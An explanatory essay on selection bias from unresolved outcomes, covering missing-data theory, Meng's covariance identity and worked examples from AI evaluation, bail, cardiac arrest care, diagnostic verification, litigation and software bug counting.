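# Selection bias when only some outcomes ever resolve

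## What goes wrong when only resolved cases are counted?

Selection bias is a systematic error that arises when the cases someone counts differ from the cases the conclusion is about. It often arises because some outcomes never become known. Forecasters get scores only on questions that events have settled, and a bug tracker holds only the bugs somebody found. A company that deploys an AI model learns how well the model did only on the tasks somebody checked. A case is *resolved* once some check, event or judgment has established its outcome. Resolved cases are rarely a random sample of all cases, so a success rate computed from them can be far from the true rate, and collecting more of them may not reduce the error.

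Statisticians have mostly studied this as a problem of missing data, and much of the theory comes from medicine and opinion polling. Leaving out the unresolved cases is common there. Carpenter and Smuk, in *Missing data*, cite a 2004 review of 71 papers in four leading medical journals. Some outcomes were missing in 89% of the papers, and of 37 trials that measured patients repeatedly, 46% analysed only the patients with complete records. Statistical software also leaves out incomplete records by default.

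$Y$ is the outcome of a case, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. $R$ is 1 if the case has resolved and 0 if it hasn't. $X$ stands for the recorded features of the case, such as its difficulty or topic, which are known whether or not it resolves. We want the true accuracy, $E[Y]$, which is the average of $Y$ over all cases, but we can compute only $E[Y \mid R=1]$, the average over resolved cases. The chance that a case with given features resolves, $P(R=1 \mid X)$, is its *resolution probability*, which statisticians call the propensity.

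$Y$ has a value here whether or not anybody ever learns it. (That is an assumption. A question so badly worded that no answer could count as right has no $Y$, and no statistical method can recover one.)

$R$ describes a case on the day of the count, when a late case looks the same as one that will never resolve. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a click on an advert with no purchase yet, which may lead to a sale next week or not at all. Waiting helps only with the late cases. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) stresses that models that allow for a never-resolving share, known in medicine as cure models, need a follow-up long enough to separate the two groups.

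Suppose an AI model attempts 1,000 tasks. It gets 90% of the 700 easy tasks right and half of the 300 hard ones, for a total of 630 + 150 = 780 and a true accuracy of 78%. But 90% of the easy tasks resolve, and only 20% of the hard ones. An evaluator therefore sees 630 easy tasks, 567 of them correct, and 60 hard tasks, 30 of them correct, and measures an accuracy of 597/690, or 86.5%.

The extra 8.5 points arise because the record is missing 310 tasks, on which the model was right only 59% of the time. The evaluator's arithmetic is correct, and so is every recorded outcome.

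Errors of this size also occur in less contrived set-ups. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 cases for a prediction model whose true accuracy was 0.75. Measured only on cases with known outcomes, its accuracy was 0.85 when easy cases were more likely to have a known outcome and 0.63 when hard cases were.

### The covariance identity

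The size of the error follows from a few lines of algebra. Since $Y$ and $R$ are each 0 or 1, the product $YR$ is 1 exactly when a case is both correct and resolved. So accuracy among resolved cases is the share of all cases that are correct and resolved, divided by the share that are resolved:

$$E[Y \mid R=1] = \frac{E[YR]}{P(R=1)}$$

Subtract the true accuracy from both sides:

$$E[Y \mid R=1] - E[Y] = \frac{E[YR] - E[Y]\,P(R=1)}{P(R=1)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,R)}{P(R=1)}$$

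The last step follows from the definition of covariance, because $E[R] = P(R=1)$. Meng (2018) derives the identity in this form in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* and describes it as a trivial variation on one that Hartley and Ross used in 1954. The identity is exact and requires no assumption about how cases come to resolve.

The bias is the covariance between being correct and being resolved, divided by the share of cases that resolve. If correctness and resolution were unrelated in the example, 0.78 × 0.69 = 53.8% of all tasks would be both correct and resolved. The actual figure is 59.7%. The difference, 0.0588, is the covariance, and dividing it by 0.69 gives 0.085, the 8.5 points above.

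The sign of the covariance between correctness and resolution determines the direction of the bias. The record overstates the model's accuracy if correct answers resolve more often than wrong ones, for whatever reason, and understates it if wrong answers resolve more often.

The bias in an estimate depends on how the chance of a known outcome covaries with the particular quantity being estimated. In two further simulations, Corbin and colleagues let that chance depend on the label itself (sick or healthy, for example), making one label twice as likely to be known as the other. Measured accuracy stayed at 0.75 because the model was equally accurate on both labels, so selecting on the label created no covariance with being correct. The true share of the model's positive calls that were right was also 0.75, but it was measured as 0.86 when positive labels were more likely to be known and as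 0.61 when negative labels were.

### Why more data does not help

The identity does not include the number of cases, so the record in the example would still be 86.5% with 100,000 tasks in the same proportions.

Adding more resolved tasks makes the estimate look more precise but doesn't remove the bias. With 690 resolved tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 84.0% to 89.1%, which already misses the true 78%. With 69,000, the interval narrows around the wrong number, running from 86.3% to 86.8%. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

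Meng also rewrites the identity as a product of three factors:

$$\text{bias} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y$ and $R$, $f$ is the share of cases that resolve, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $Y$. In the example, the product is 0.307 × 0.670 × 0.414, which is again 0.085. This form allows a comparison with a random sample. A random sample of about 23 tasks, all of them checked, would also have a typical error of 8.5 points, so by this measure the 690 resolved tasks give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 23 randomly chosen tasks.

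A correlation of 0.3 is large, and far smaller ones can distort estimates when only a small part of a population responds. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting that choice in a large survey. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, has the same mean squared error as one based on a random sample of about 400.

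Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise on unweighted data from the 60,000 respondents to a 2024 election study and found the same pattern. For estimating Trump's vote share, each state's sample was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22 voters, whether it had 85 people or 4,222. The estimates for California and Texas, among the largest samples, missed by more than ten standard errors. The estimates for Vermont and Wyoming stayed within the usual intervals, mostly because those intervals were so wide.

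Meng and Chooi could calculate these correlations only because an election eventually reveals the true total. They couldn't have calculated $\rho$ from the sample alone, since everyone in it has $R=1$. In most settings where cases stay open, no comparable event reveals the true total.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended a large COVID-19 survey against an analysis based on Meng's correlation. They objected that Meng's framework covers only one goal, estimating a population figure at a point in time, and doesn't account for measurement error. Both objections seem right. A record with a constant bias can still be used to track change well, and if an automatic check passes wrong answers, the recorded $Y$ is wrong for some cases, which is an error separate from the selection bias. But neither objection makes the 86.5% a sound estimate of the model's accuracy.

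Comparing two models does not necessarily cancel the bias, because the models may differ in which of their answers resolve. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) treats the rule for choosing which answers to check as part of the measuring instrument, and reports that changing this rule can change which system looks more accurate.

### Three kinds of missingness

Whether unresolved cases make a record misleading, and whether the record can then be corrected, depends on why the cases stay open. The standard classification goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which gives the conditions under which an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. The definitions are short when only $Y$ can be missing.

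Outcomes are **missing completely at random** when resolution is unrelated to anything about the case, so $P(R=1 \mid Y, X) = P(R=1)$. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives the example of a laboratory result lost because somebody dropped the test tube. The covariance is then zero apart from chance variation, and the resolved cases give the right average, though less precisely than if every case had resolved.

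Outcomes are **missing at random** when resolution depends only on recorded features, so $P(R=1 \mid Y, X) = P(R=1 \mid X)$. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) give the example of blood pressure in medical records in *What is the difference between missing completely at random*. Doctors measure it more often in older patients and those with heart disease, who also tend to have higher readings, so the average recorded reading is too high. But among patients of the same age and disease status, those with and without a reading may well have similar blood pressure.

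Outcomes are **missing not at random** when resolution still depends on the outcome after accounting for all recorded features, so $P(R=1 \mid Y, X)$ varies with $Y$. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example, a doctor who can see that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh them, so among patients with otherwise identical records, the heavier ones are more likely to have a recorded body mass index.

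The term "missing at random" is misleading because it allows for large systematic differences between resolved and unresolved cases. Bhaskaran and Smeeth wrote their paper because researchers kept taking it literally. According to Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention "missing completely at random" and used a different notion, data "observed at random"; the definition that most people now use follows the later textbook by Roderick Little and Rubin. Seaman and colleagues also found that authors disagreed about whether "missing at random" is a condition on only the pattern of gaps that occurred or on every pattern that could have occurred. The definitions above use the second, stronger reading.

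Whether data are missing at random also depends on what $X$ contains. If resolution depends on difficulty, removing difficulty from $X$ makes the same data missing not at random. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* that conditioning on every recorded variable can also make things worse, because an extra variable can create a new dependence. In their analysis of changes in sexual identity among people in Stockholm, they concluded that income should stay out of the model because including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero. They want investigators to justify assuming that data are missing at random by asking what causes a value to go missing, rather than assuming it by habit.

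### Scenarios A and B

For the 1,000 tasks, the missing-data mechanism depends on who checks the answers and what makes them stop. In the example so far, *scenario A*, a hard task resolves 20% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Outcomes are therefore missing at random given difficulty. Accuracy among resolved tasks is off by 8.5 points overall but correct within each group: 90% (567/630) for easy tasks and 50% (30/60) for hard ones.

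In *scenario B*, a correct answer to a hard task is easier to confirm than a wrong one is to refute, so the data are missing not at random. A program that works passes its tests and somebody closes the ticket, while a subtly broken one sits in a queue. If correct hard answers resolve 30% of the time and wrong ones 10%, then 45 of the 150 correct answers and 15 of the 150 wrong ones resolve. The total is still 60 hard tasks, but now 75% of them are correct. Nothing changes for the easy tasks, and recorded accuracy rises to 612/690, or 88.7%.

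| Tasks | Total | Truly correct | Resolved (A and B) | Resolved and correct, A | Resolved and correct, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 630 | 630 | 567 | 567 |
| Hard | 300 | 150 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 690 | 597 (86.5%) | 612 (88.7%) |

The covariance has two components, one between the two difficulty groups and one within them. The between-group component is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.0588, which is all of the covariance in scenario A. Scenario B adds a covariance of 0.05 within the hard group, which makes up 30% of all tasks, so this contributes 0.015. Dividing scenario B's total of 0.0738 by 0.69 gives a bias of 10.7 points.

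The additional 2.2 points look minor only because hard tasks make up just 60 of the 690 tasks in the record. On hard tasks alone, the record is off by 25 points. Because of this error, reweighting the groups by difficulty cannot repair scenario B, though it can repair scenario A.

The resolution rates can't show which scenario one is in, because 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones resolve in both. The rates do rule out "missing completely at random", but such checks can establish little more. Carpenter and Smuk recommend modelling $R$ on the recorded variables for clues, but they add that no analysis of the data can definitively separate missing at random from missing not at random. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes testable consequences of missing at random when two or more variables are incomplete, though a test can refute the assumption but not verify it.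 In the example only $Y$ is incomplete, so the assumption can't be tested this way.

The recorded accuracy on hard tasks is 50% in A and 75% in B, but an evaluator who doesn't know that the true figure is 50% can't tell from this that B's record is biased. If a different model really got 75% of hard tasks right, and hard tasks resolved 20% of the time regardless of the answer, 45 of its 225 correct hard answers and 15 of its 75 wrong ones would resolve. Every count in the evaluator's record would then be the same as in scenario B.

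Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that any missing-not-at-random model of a set of observed data has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits those data exactly as well. The two models differ in what they imply about the unobserved outcomes. Here, true accuracy is 78% in scenario B and 85.5% in its counterpart. The whole difference comes from the 240 hard tasks that never resolved, of which the model being tested got 105 right in scenario B and 180 right in the counterpart.

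## Which cases stay unresolved, and which way does the bias run?

An evaluator who can't detect the bias from the counts can still ask who checks cases to resolve them and what prompts each check. The answers often show the direction of the bias, even when its size stays unknown.

### An earlier decision hides the outcome

A judge finds out whether a defendant comes back to court only after granting bail, because a defendant in jail can't fail to appear. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use bail to introduce *selective labels*, outcomes that people see only when an earlier decision allowed it. They wanted to compare judges with algorithms that predict who will fail to appear. But an algorithm may favour releasing some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows whether those people would have come back.

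Suppose that 300 of 1,000 defendants would miss their hearing if released, and that a judge releases 700. If the judge chooses at random, about 210 of the 700 miss their hearing, which matches the true rate of 30%. A judge with perfect foresight releases only the 700 who would appear, so the recorded failure rate is zero. Real judges presumably fall between the two. Their records make defendants as a group look safer than they are, and the gap grows as judges get better at spotting risk.

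Judges also notice things that no database contains, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. Two defendants with identical files may then differ in risk, with the riskier one in jail, which makes the outcomes missing not at random. (Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this by exploiting differences between judges.)

Anyone who trains a model on bail records has to decide how to treat defendants who stayed in jail. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compared five approaches on records from Pennsylvania, including a new way of filling in the missing outcomes. They warn of a feedback loop in which a model trained on past bail refusals can influence later ones, which hide more outcomes. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty for AI systems in general,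 where the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

Doctors face a comparable decision about patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. If they expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether that patient would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,497 patients at one American medical centre. Only 1,068 had a usable outcome, and 726 of those (68%) regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Of the other 1,429 patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support, and 562 had organ failure or another arrest before it was clear whether they would recover.

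The 68% recovery rate among resolved cases is almost certainly far too high for the whole group. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had 38 specialists review the unresolved cases from nearly the same set of patients. Three or four specialists estimated each patient's chance of waking and surviving if treatment had continued. In 86% of cases, every reviewer put that chance below 10%. If all 1,429 unresolved patients had had a 10% chance, the recovery rate for the whole group would be about 35%.

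Most research on cardiac arrest counts these patients as failures rather than dropping them, which pushes the estimate the other way. In 64% of the unresolved cases, at least one reviewer put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, and in 16% every reviewer did. The recovery rate in Elmer and colleagues' cohort is 26% if every unresolved patient counts as a failure and 86% if every one counts as a success.

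Counting the deaths as failures can also create a self-fulfilling prophecy. If doctors withdraw treatment whenever they see a certain clinical sign, the patients with that sign die, and the sign looks like a reliable predictor of death whether or not it is one. The reviewers may have been biased in the same way, because they knew that the patients had died and had built up their expertise without learning what would have happened to such patients if treatment had continued. When the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered and hid the outcome, the reviewers' median answer was "more likely than not to awaken and survive", but this is little evidence of their accuracy on the patients who died.

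Shen and colleagues used the reviewers' estimates to test prediction models. They used the AUROC to measure how well each model ranked resolved patients. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who recovered a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A neural network trained only on resolved patients reached 0.882. But for unresolved patients, its predicted chances of recovery differed from the reviewers' average estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and they were generally too high.

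A second network, which also learned from the reviewers' estimates, cut that gap to 5 points with an AUROC of 0.884, but its probabilities for resolved patients were much worse. Its Brier score (mean squared error) on those patients was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first network and 0.25 for a model that always answers 50%. Neither network is clearly the better choice, but an evaluator who looked only at how well they ranked resolved patients would have thought them interchangeable.

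### A suspicious result triggers the check

Definitive medical tests are often expensive or invasive, so doctors tend to order them after a cheaper test comes back positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed the resulting error, now called *verification bias*.

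Verification bias distorts a test's *sensitivity* and *specificity* in opposite directions. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Doctors verify every positive result but only one in ten negatives, chosen at random.

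| Test result | Ill | Healthy | Ill and verified | Healthy and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |

Among verified people, sensitivity is 80/82, or 98%, and specificity is 81/171, or 47%. Nine in ten negative results are missing for both ill and healthy people. A negative result is wrong if the person is ill and correct if the person is healthy, so the record has lost most of the wrong results for ill people and most of the correct results for healthy people. The share of results that are correct falls from 89% among everyone tested to 64% among verified people.

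The size of the distortion depends on how much more often doctors verify positives than negatives. If they verify a share $v_+$ of positives and $v_-$ of negatives, true sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ become recorded values $s'$ and $c'$, where

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{v_+}{v_-} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{v_-}{v_+}$$

Here $v_+/v_-$ is 10, so the recorded odds that the test catches an ill person rise from 4 to 40, and the recorded odds that it clears a healthy one fall from 9 to 0.9. If doctors verified no negatives at all, recorded sensitivity would be 100% and recorded specificity would be zero, however accurate the test was.

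Selective verification does not bias every figure. In both the full group and the verified one, 47% of people who test positive are ill and 98% of those who test negative are healthy. These percentages match because verification depends only on the test result, so the outcomes are missing at random given that result. That would no longer hold if doctors chose to verify the negative patients who worried them. If the 83 verified negatives included 10 of the 20 ill people whom the test missed, instead of 2, only 88% of verified negatives would be healthy. Recorded sensitivity would be 89%, closer to the truth than before, but only because the second selection happens to offset part of the first.

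Verification bias is common in published research. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the definitive examination. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. The same problem arises in checking algorithms that search health records for patients with a given disease, because investigators often read the charts of all the patients the algorithm flagged and few or none of the others, according to *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026).

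In these examples somebody evaluates an existing test on a selected group. When a model also learns from the selected group, the bias can reverse its ranking of patients. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. The syndrome includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which an electrocardiogram (ECG) may look normal. Confirming the diagnosis requires an invasive examination with a catheter. In their emergency-department data, 2,437 visits led to catheterisation within ten days, and 65,854 led to neither that nor a stress test.

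Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. The models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among these patients. Untested patients have no such label, so the researchers checked whether the same scores predicted major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days. These AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, so untested patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

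Their explanation is that doctors rarely catheterise a patient with a normal ECG unless something else alarms them, such as symptoms or a blood test result that isn't in the ECG model's data. Catheterised patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model trained only on catheterised patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign.

A simulation with known probabilities shows how strong the effect can be. At the most selective testing policy, with 70% of illness invisible on the ECG, the simulation's settings imply these rates of illness:

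| Patients | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 75% | 56% |
| Untested | 14% | 56% |

A model that estimated the risks of tested patients perfectly would thus rank untested patients backwards, with an AUROC of 0.38. The reversal required both selective testing and illness that the ECG can't show. Weighting the tested patients by a testing probability estimated from the ECG alone made no difference. Weighting by the true testing probabilities, which also depended on clinical signs hidden from the model, raised the AUROC to 0.638.

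The hospital results are harder to interpret than the simulation because the tested and untested patients are compared on different outcomes. Schubert and colleagues also trained a separate model for each form of the disease on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had the invasive examination, then applied these models to the emergency patients. Among the untested, the model for heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery had an AUROC of 0.709 for 30-day events, while the model for unstable angina had 0.310. That fits the theory, since a blocked artery tends to show on an ECG and unstable angina may not.

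But the unstable-angina model also scored only 0.402 for the same events among catheterised patients, so it ranked people backwards even within the tested group. In its training data, no ECG counted as both unstable angina and a heart attack, so the model may have learned to give low scores to ECGs that look like heart attacks. The simulation shows that selective testing can reverse a ranking, and the hospital data are consistent with that but don't establish it as the cause.

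### Clear cases settle in private

In the running example, easy tasks resolve and hard ones stay open. In litigation, the easy cases are often the ones that never reach a verdict, because when both sides can see who would win, they have good reason to settle. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach trial are therefore not a random sample. They also predicted that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of trials whatever the legal standard, provided both sides have equal amounts at stake.

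Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model. Each dispute is a point $y$ on a line that measures how badly the defendant behaved, and the plaintiff wins at trial if $y$ is at or above a legal standard $y^*$. Both sides know $y^*$, but each estimates $y$ with its own random error. From these estimates the plaintiff arrives at a probability $P_p$ that the plaintiff will win, and the defendant arrives at a probability $P_d$ of the same event. Let $J$ be the damages, $C$ the two sides' combined cost of a trial and $S$ their combined cost of settling. They go to trial when the least the plaintiff would accept exceeds the most the defendant would pay, which works out as

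$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

A case goes to trial only if the plaintiff puts the chance of a plaintiff win higher than the defendant does, and the gap is larger than the extra cost of a trial as a share of the damages.

Such disagreements arise mostly in close cases. Suppose the defendant's estimate of $y$ is one standard deviation lower than the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff expects to win with 50% probability and the defendant puts that probability at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff places it two standard deviations below the standard, the estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. If the extra costs of trial are, say, 20% of the damages, the close case goes to trial and the weak one settles. Very strong cases settle for the same reason.

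The disputes left for trial lie near $y^*$, about equally many on each side. As the parties' errors shrink towards zero, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%.

Such a trial record is biased towards 50%. A 50% win rate at trial understates plaintiffs' success by 30 points if they would win 80% of all disputes, and overstates it by 30 if they would win 20%. The win rate at trial also shifts when one side has more at stake. A doctor who fears for their reputation has more to lose from a malpractice verdict than the patient has to gain, so they will pay more to settle a claim they seem likely to lose. As a result, doctors win most of the claims that reach trial.

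The general claim that tried cases differ from settled ones has held up well. Klerman and Lee think the best test is a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who had experts review malpractice files whether or not the claim had settled. Only 10% of claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't, so malpractice trials understate how often patients have a good case. One exception is New York City cases where lawyers worked for a share of the award. The average settlement in those cases almost equalled the average trial award once losses counted as zero, which suggests little selection.

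The 50% prediction has done less well. Nearly all studies find some other win rate, though few test the theory properly, because it predicts 50% only as the parties' errors approach zero. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to that limit because they saw that about 1% of cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial, and a better estimate of the American settlement rate is about two-thirds.

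The Priest-Klein model fits better in tests that account for the trial rate. Joel Waldfogel found in 1995 that plaintiffs won close to half of trials where about a tenth of cases were tried, but that win rates deviated widely from half where trials were common. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, estimated trial and win rates together and found that the model fitted four of six types of case. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, analysed about half a million observations from Taiwan, where fewer than 25% of cases settle. Their evidence also supported the model, including its prediction that win rates approach 50% as trials become rare.

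The main rival theory assumes that one side knows more than the other. If defendants know whether they are at fault, those at fault settle and the rest go to trial, so plaintiffs win a smaller share of trials than they would if every dispute were tried. Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that any win rate at trial is possible under this theory. Chang and Hubbard's results count against the version in which only one side has private information, though they call their conclusion very tentative. An evaluator who knows only that clear cases settle should expect a biased record, but shouldn't expect the win rate to be 50%.

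To see the reversal in the 1,000 tasks, suppose users accept most easy answers without telling anybody, so that only 20% of easy tasks resolve, while formal review resolves 90% of hard ones. Then 140 easy tasks resolve, 126 of them correctly, and 270 hard tasks resolve, 135 of them correctly. Recorded accuracy is 261/410, or 63.7%, which is 14.3 points below the true 78%. The covariance between correctness and resolution is −0.0588, the same size as in scenario A but with the opposite sign. The error is larger than scenario A's 8.5 points because only 41% of tasks resolve, compared with 69% there.

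The table gives the usual direction of the bias for each process. It leaves out cases where the outcome itself affects whether anybody records it, as can happen when users rate a chatbot's answers or researchers don't report failures.

| Process | Which cases resolve | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Judges decide on bail | Defendants who seem likely to return | Too few failures to appear |
| Doctors decide whether to continue life support | Mostly patients with better prospects | Recovery rate too high, or too low if all unresolved patients count as failures |
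| A positive result prompts a definitive test | Most positives, few negatives | Sensitivity too high, specificity too low |
| Parties settle clear disputes | Close disputes | Win rate pulled towards 50% if stakes are equal, and lower if defendants have more at stake or know more |

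## What do the bugs that were found say about those that were not?

A defendant in jail or a patient whose treatment ended still has a file, so researchers can count the cases without an outcome. There is no such record of undiscovered bugs, so anyone who wants to know how many remain in a program, or how much harm they could do, has to work from the bugs that have been found.

The bugs that were found are mostly ones that users trigger often or that testers can easily search for. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM used records from nine products to estimate how often individual faults caused failures. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure on a given machine only once every 5,000 years, on average. In a typical product, only about 2% of faults caused a failure at least once every five years, on average. At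 these rates, the 2% would have caused well over half of all failures, and the rarest third less than 1%.

Suppose 1,000 customers each run such a program for a year. A fault that causes a failure once every five years on average will cause about 200 failures, so somebody will almost certainly report it. A fault that causes one every 5,000 years on average has only an 18% chance of causing any failures in that time.

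Few public records allow this kind of calculation. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that most fault data include no measure of how much people used the software. Without one, a long list of reported bugs could mean that a program is unreliable or just that many people use it. IBM had such a measure because it charged customers by machine usage.

A fault that surfaces once in 5,000 years hardly matters to ordinary users, but an attacker who discovers it may be able to trigger it at will.

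### Estimating the total from overlap

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many animals in a later catch carry marks. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, credit the security researcher Dan Geer with applying this method, called *capture-recapture*, to software flaws. In their example, biologists mark 41 frogs in a pond and later catch 62, of which 6 have marks. The estimate is 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424 frogs.

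With bugs, two searchers take the place of the two catches. One finds $n_1$ bugs, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ bugs are on both lists. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, $m/n_2$, serves as an estimate of the share of all $N$ bugs that the first searcher found, $n_1/N$. Setting these equal gives

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The method assumes that the bugs on one searcher's list are no easier for the other searcher than the rest. In practice they usually are easier. Suppose a program has 100 shallow bugs, which any searcher finds with probability 0.8, and 100 deep ones, which any searcher finds with probability 0.05. Two people search independently, with these average results:

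| Bugs | Total | Each searcher finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 100 | 80 | 64 | 4 |
| Deep | 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 90.25 |
| All | 200 | 85 | 64.25 | 94.25 |

The estimate is 85 × 85 / 64.25, or about 112 bugs. The two lists together contain about 106 different bugs, so the estimate implies that about 7 remain unfound. The actual number is 94, and 90 of those are deep. Almost all of the overlap comes from shallow bugs, so the estimate is close to a count of shallow bugs alone.

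The size of the error follows from how the searchers' chances vary together. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two searchers' chances of finding a given bug, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ the averages over all bugs. The expected overlap is $N$ times the average of $p_1 p_2$, so for reasonably large counts

$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{Cov}(p_1, p_2)/(\bar p_1 \bar p_2)}$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.141 and both averages are 0.425, which gives an estimate of 200/1.78, or 112. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low, and a negative one makes it too high. For example, if the second searcher found deep bugs with probability 0.8 and shallow ones with probability 0.05, each searcher would still find 85 bugs, but only 8 in common, and the estimate would be about 903.

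The counts do not show this, because a program with 112 bugs, each of which any searcher finds with probability 0.756, would also produce lists of 85 with an overlap of 64.

Aggarwal and Singh also describe a variant for successive searches of equal effort, where developers fix each bug before the next search. The estimate is then $n_1^2/(n_1 - n_2)$, where $n_2$ counts the bugs that the second search finds among those left. In the example, the second search would find about 21 new bugs, and the estimate would again be 112. They use invented figures to contrast human testers, who find 80 flaws and then 60, with an AI system that finds 800 and then 720. The estimates are 320 and 8,000. They conclude that flaws were probably always plentiful and that earlier searchers lacked the means to find them. That may well be right, but invented figures can't support it. The estimate is also very sensitive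 to the second count when the two counts are close. If the AI system had found 760 flaws the second time instead of 720, the estimate would have doubled to 16,000.

The 1,000 tasks are easier to handle because every task has a recorded difficulty. The model gave 220 wrong answers, 70 on easy tasks and 150 on hard ones. Suppose two reviewers independently look for wrong answers, and each spots one with probability 0.9 on an easy task and 0.2 on a hard one. Each reviewer finds 93, with about 63 in common, so the estimated total is 138 wrong answers. That implies an accuracy of 86.2%, almost as far from the true 78% as the original record was.

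Separate estimates for easy and hard tasks give 63 × 63 / 56.7 = 70 and 30 × 30 / 6 = 150. Both are correct because difficulty accounts for all the variation in the reviewers' success. The estimate for hard tasks would still be imprecise, since it depends on an overlap of about six answers. An overlap of four would give 225, and one of nine would give 100. Bugs also rarely come labeled with how hard they were to find.

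### The chance that the next bug is new

Someone deciding whether to release a program may not need to know the number of remaining bugs. The chance that the next failure comes from an unknown bug is often more useful, and it is easier to estimate. I. J. Good published the standard method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The *Good-Turing estimate* is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of bugs that appear exactly once among them. If 1,000 failure reports include five bugs that only one report mentions, the estimated chance that the next report concerns a new bug is 0.5%.

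This works because the estimate measures how often a report describes a bug that no other report mentions. If we shuffle the 1,000 reports and look at the last one, its bug is missing from the other 999 if and only if that bug was reported once in total, which happens with probability $f_1/n$.

Now suppose users of the 200-bug program send in failure reports. Each shallow bug causes 0.95% of failures and each deep one 0.05%. After 1,000 reports, users have almost certainly reported every shallow bug, but about 61 deep bugs are still unknown, and together they cause 3% of failures. About 30 bugs appear exactly once in the reports, so the Good-Turing estimate of that share is 30/1,000, which is also 3%. The estimate is right about the risk to users, though it doesn't show how many bugs are still unknown.

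*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the idea to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and runs the software on them. The paper compared these inputs to insects that ecologists sample in a rainforest. An input's species is some feature of what the software did with it, such as the path it took through the code. The share of inputs whose species appeared only once estimates the chance that the next input produces new behaviour.

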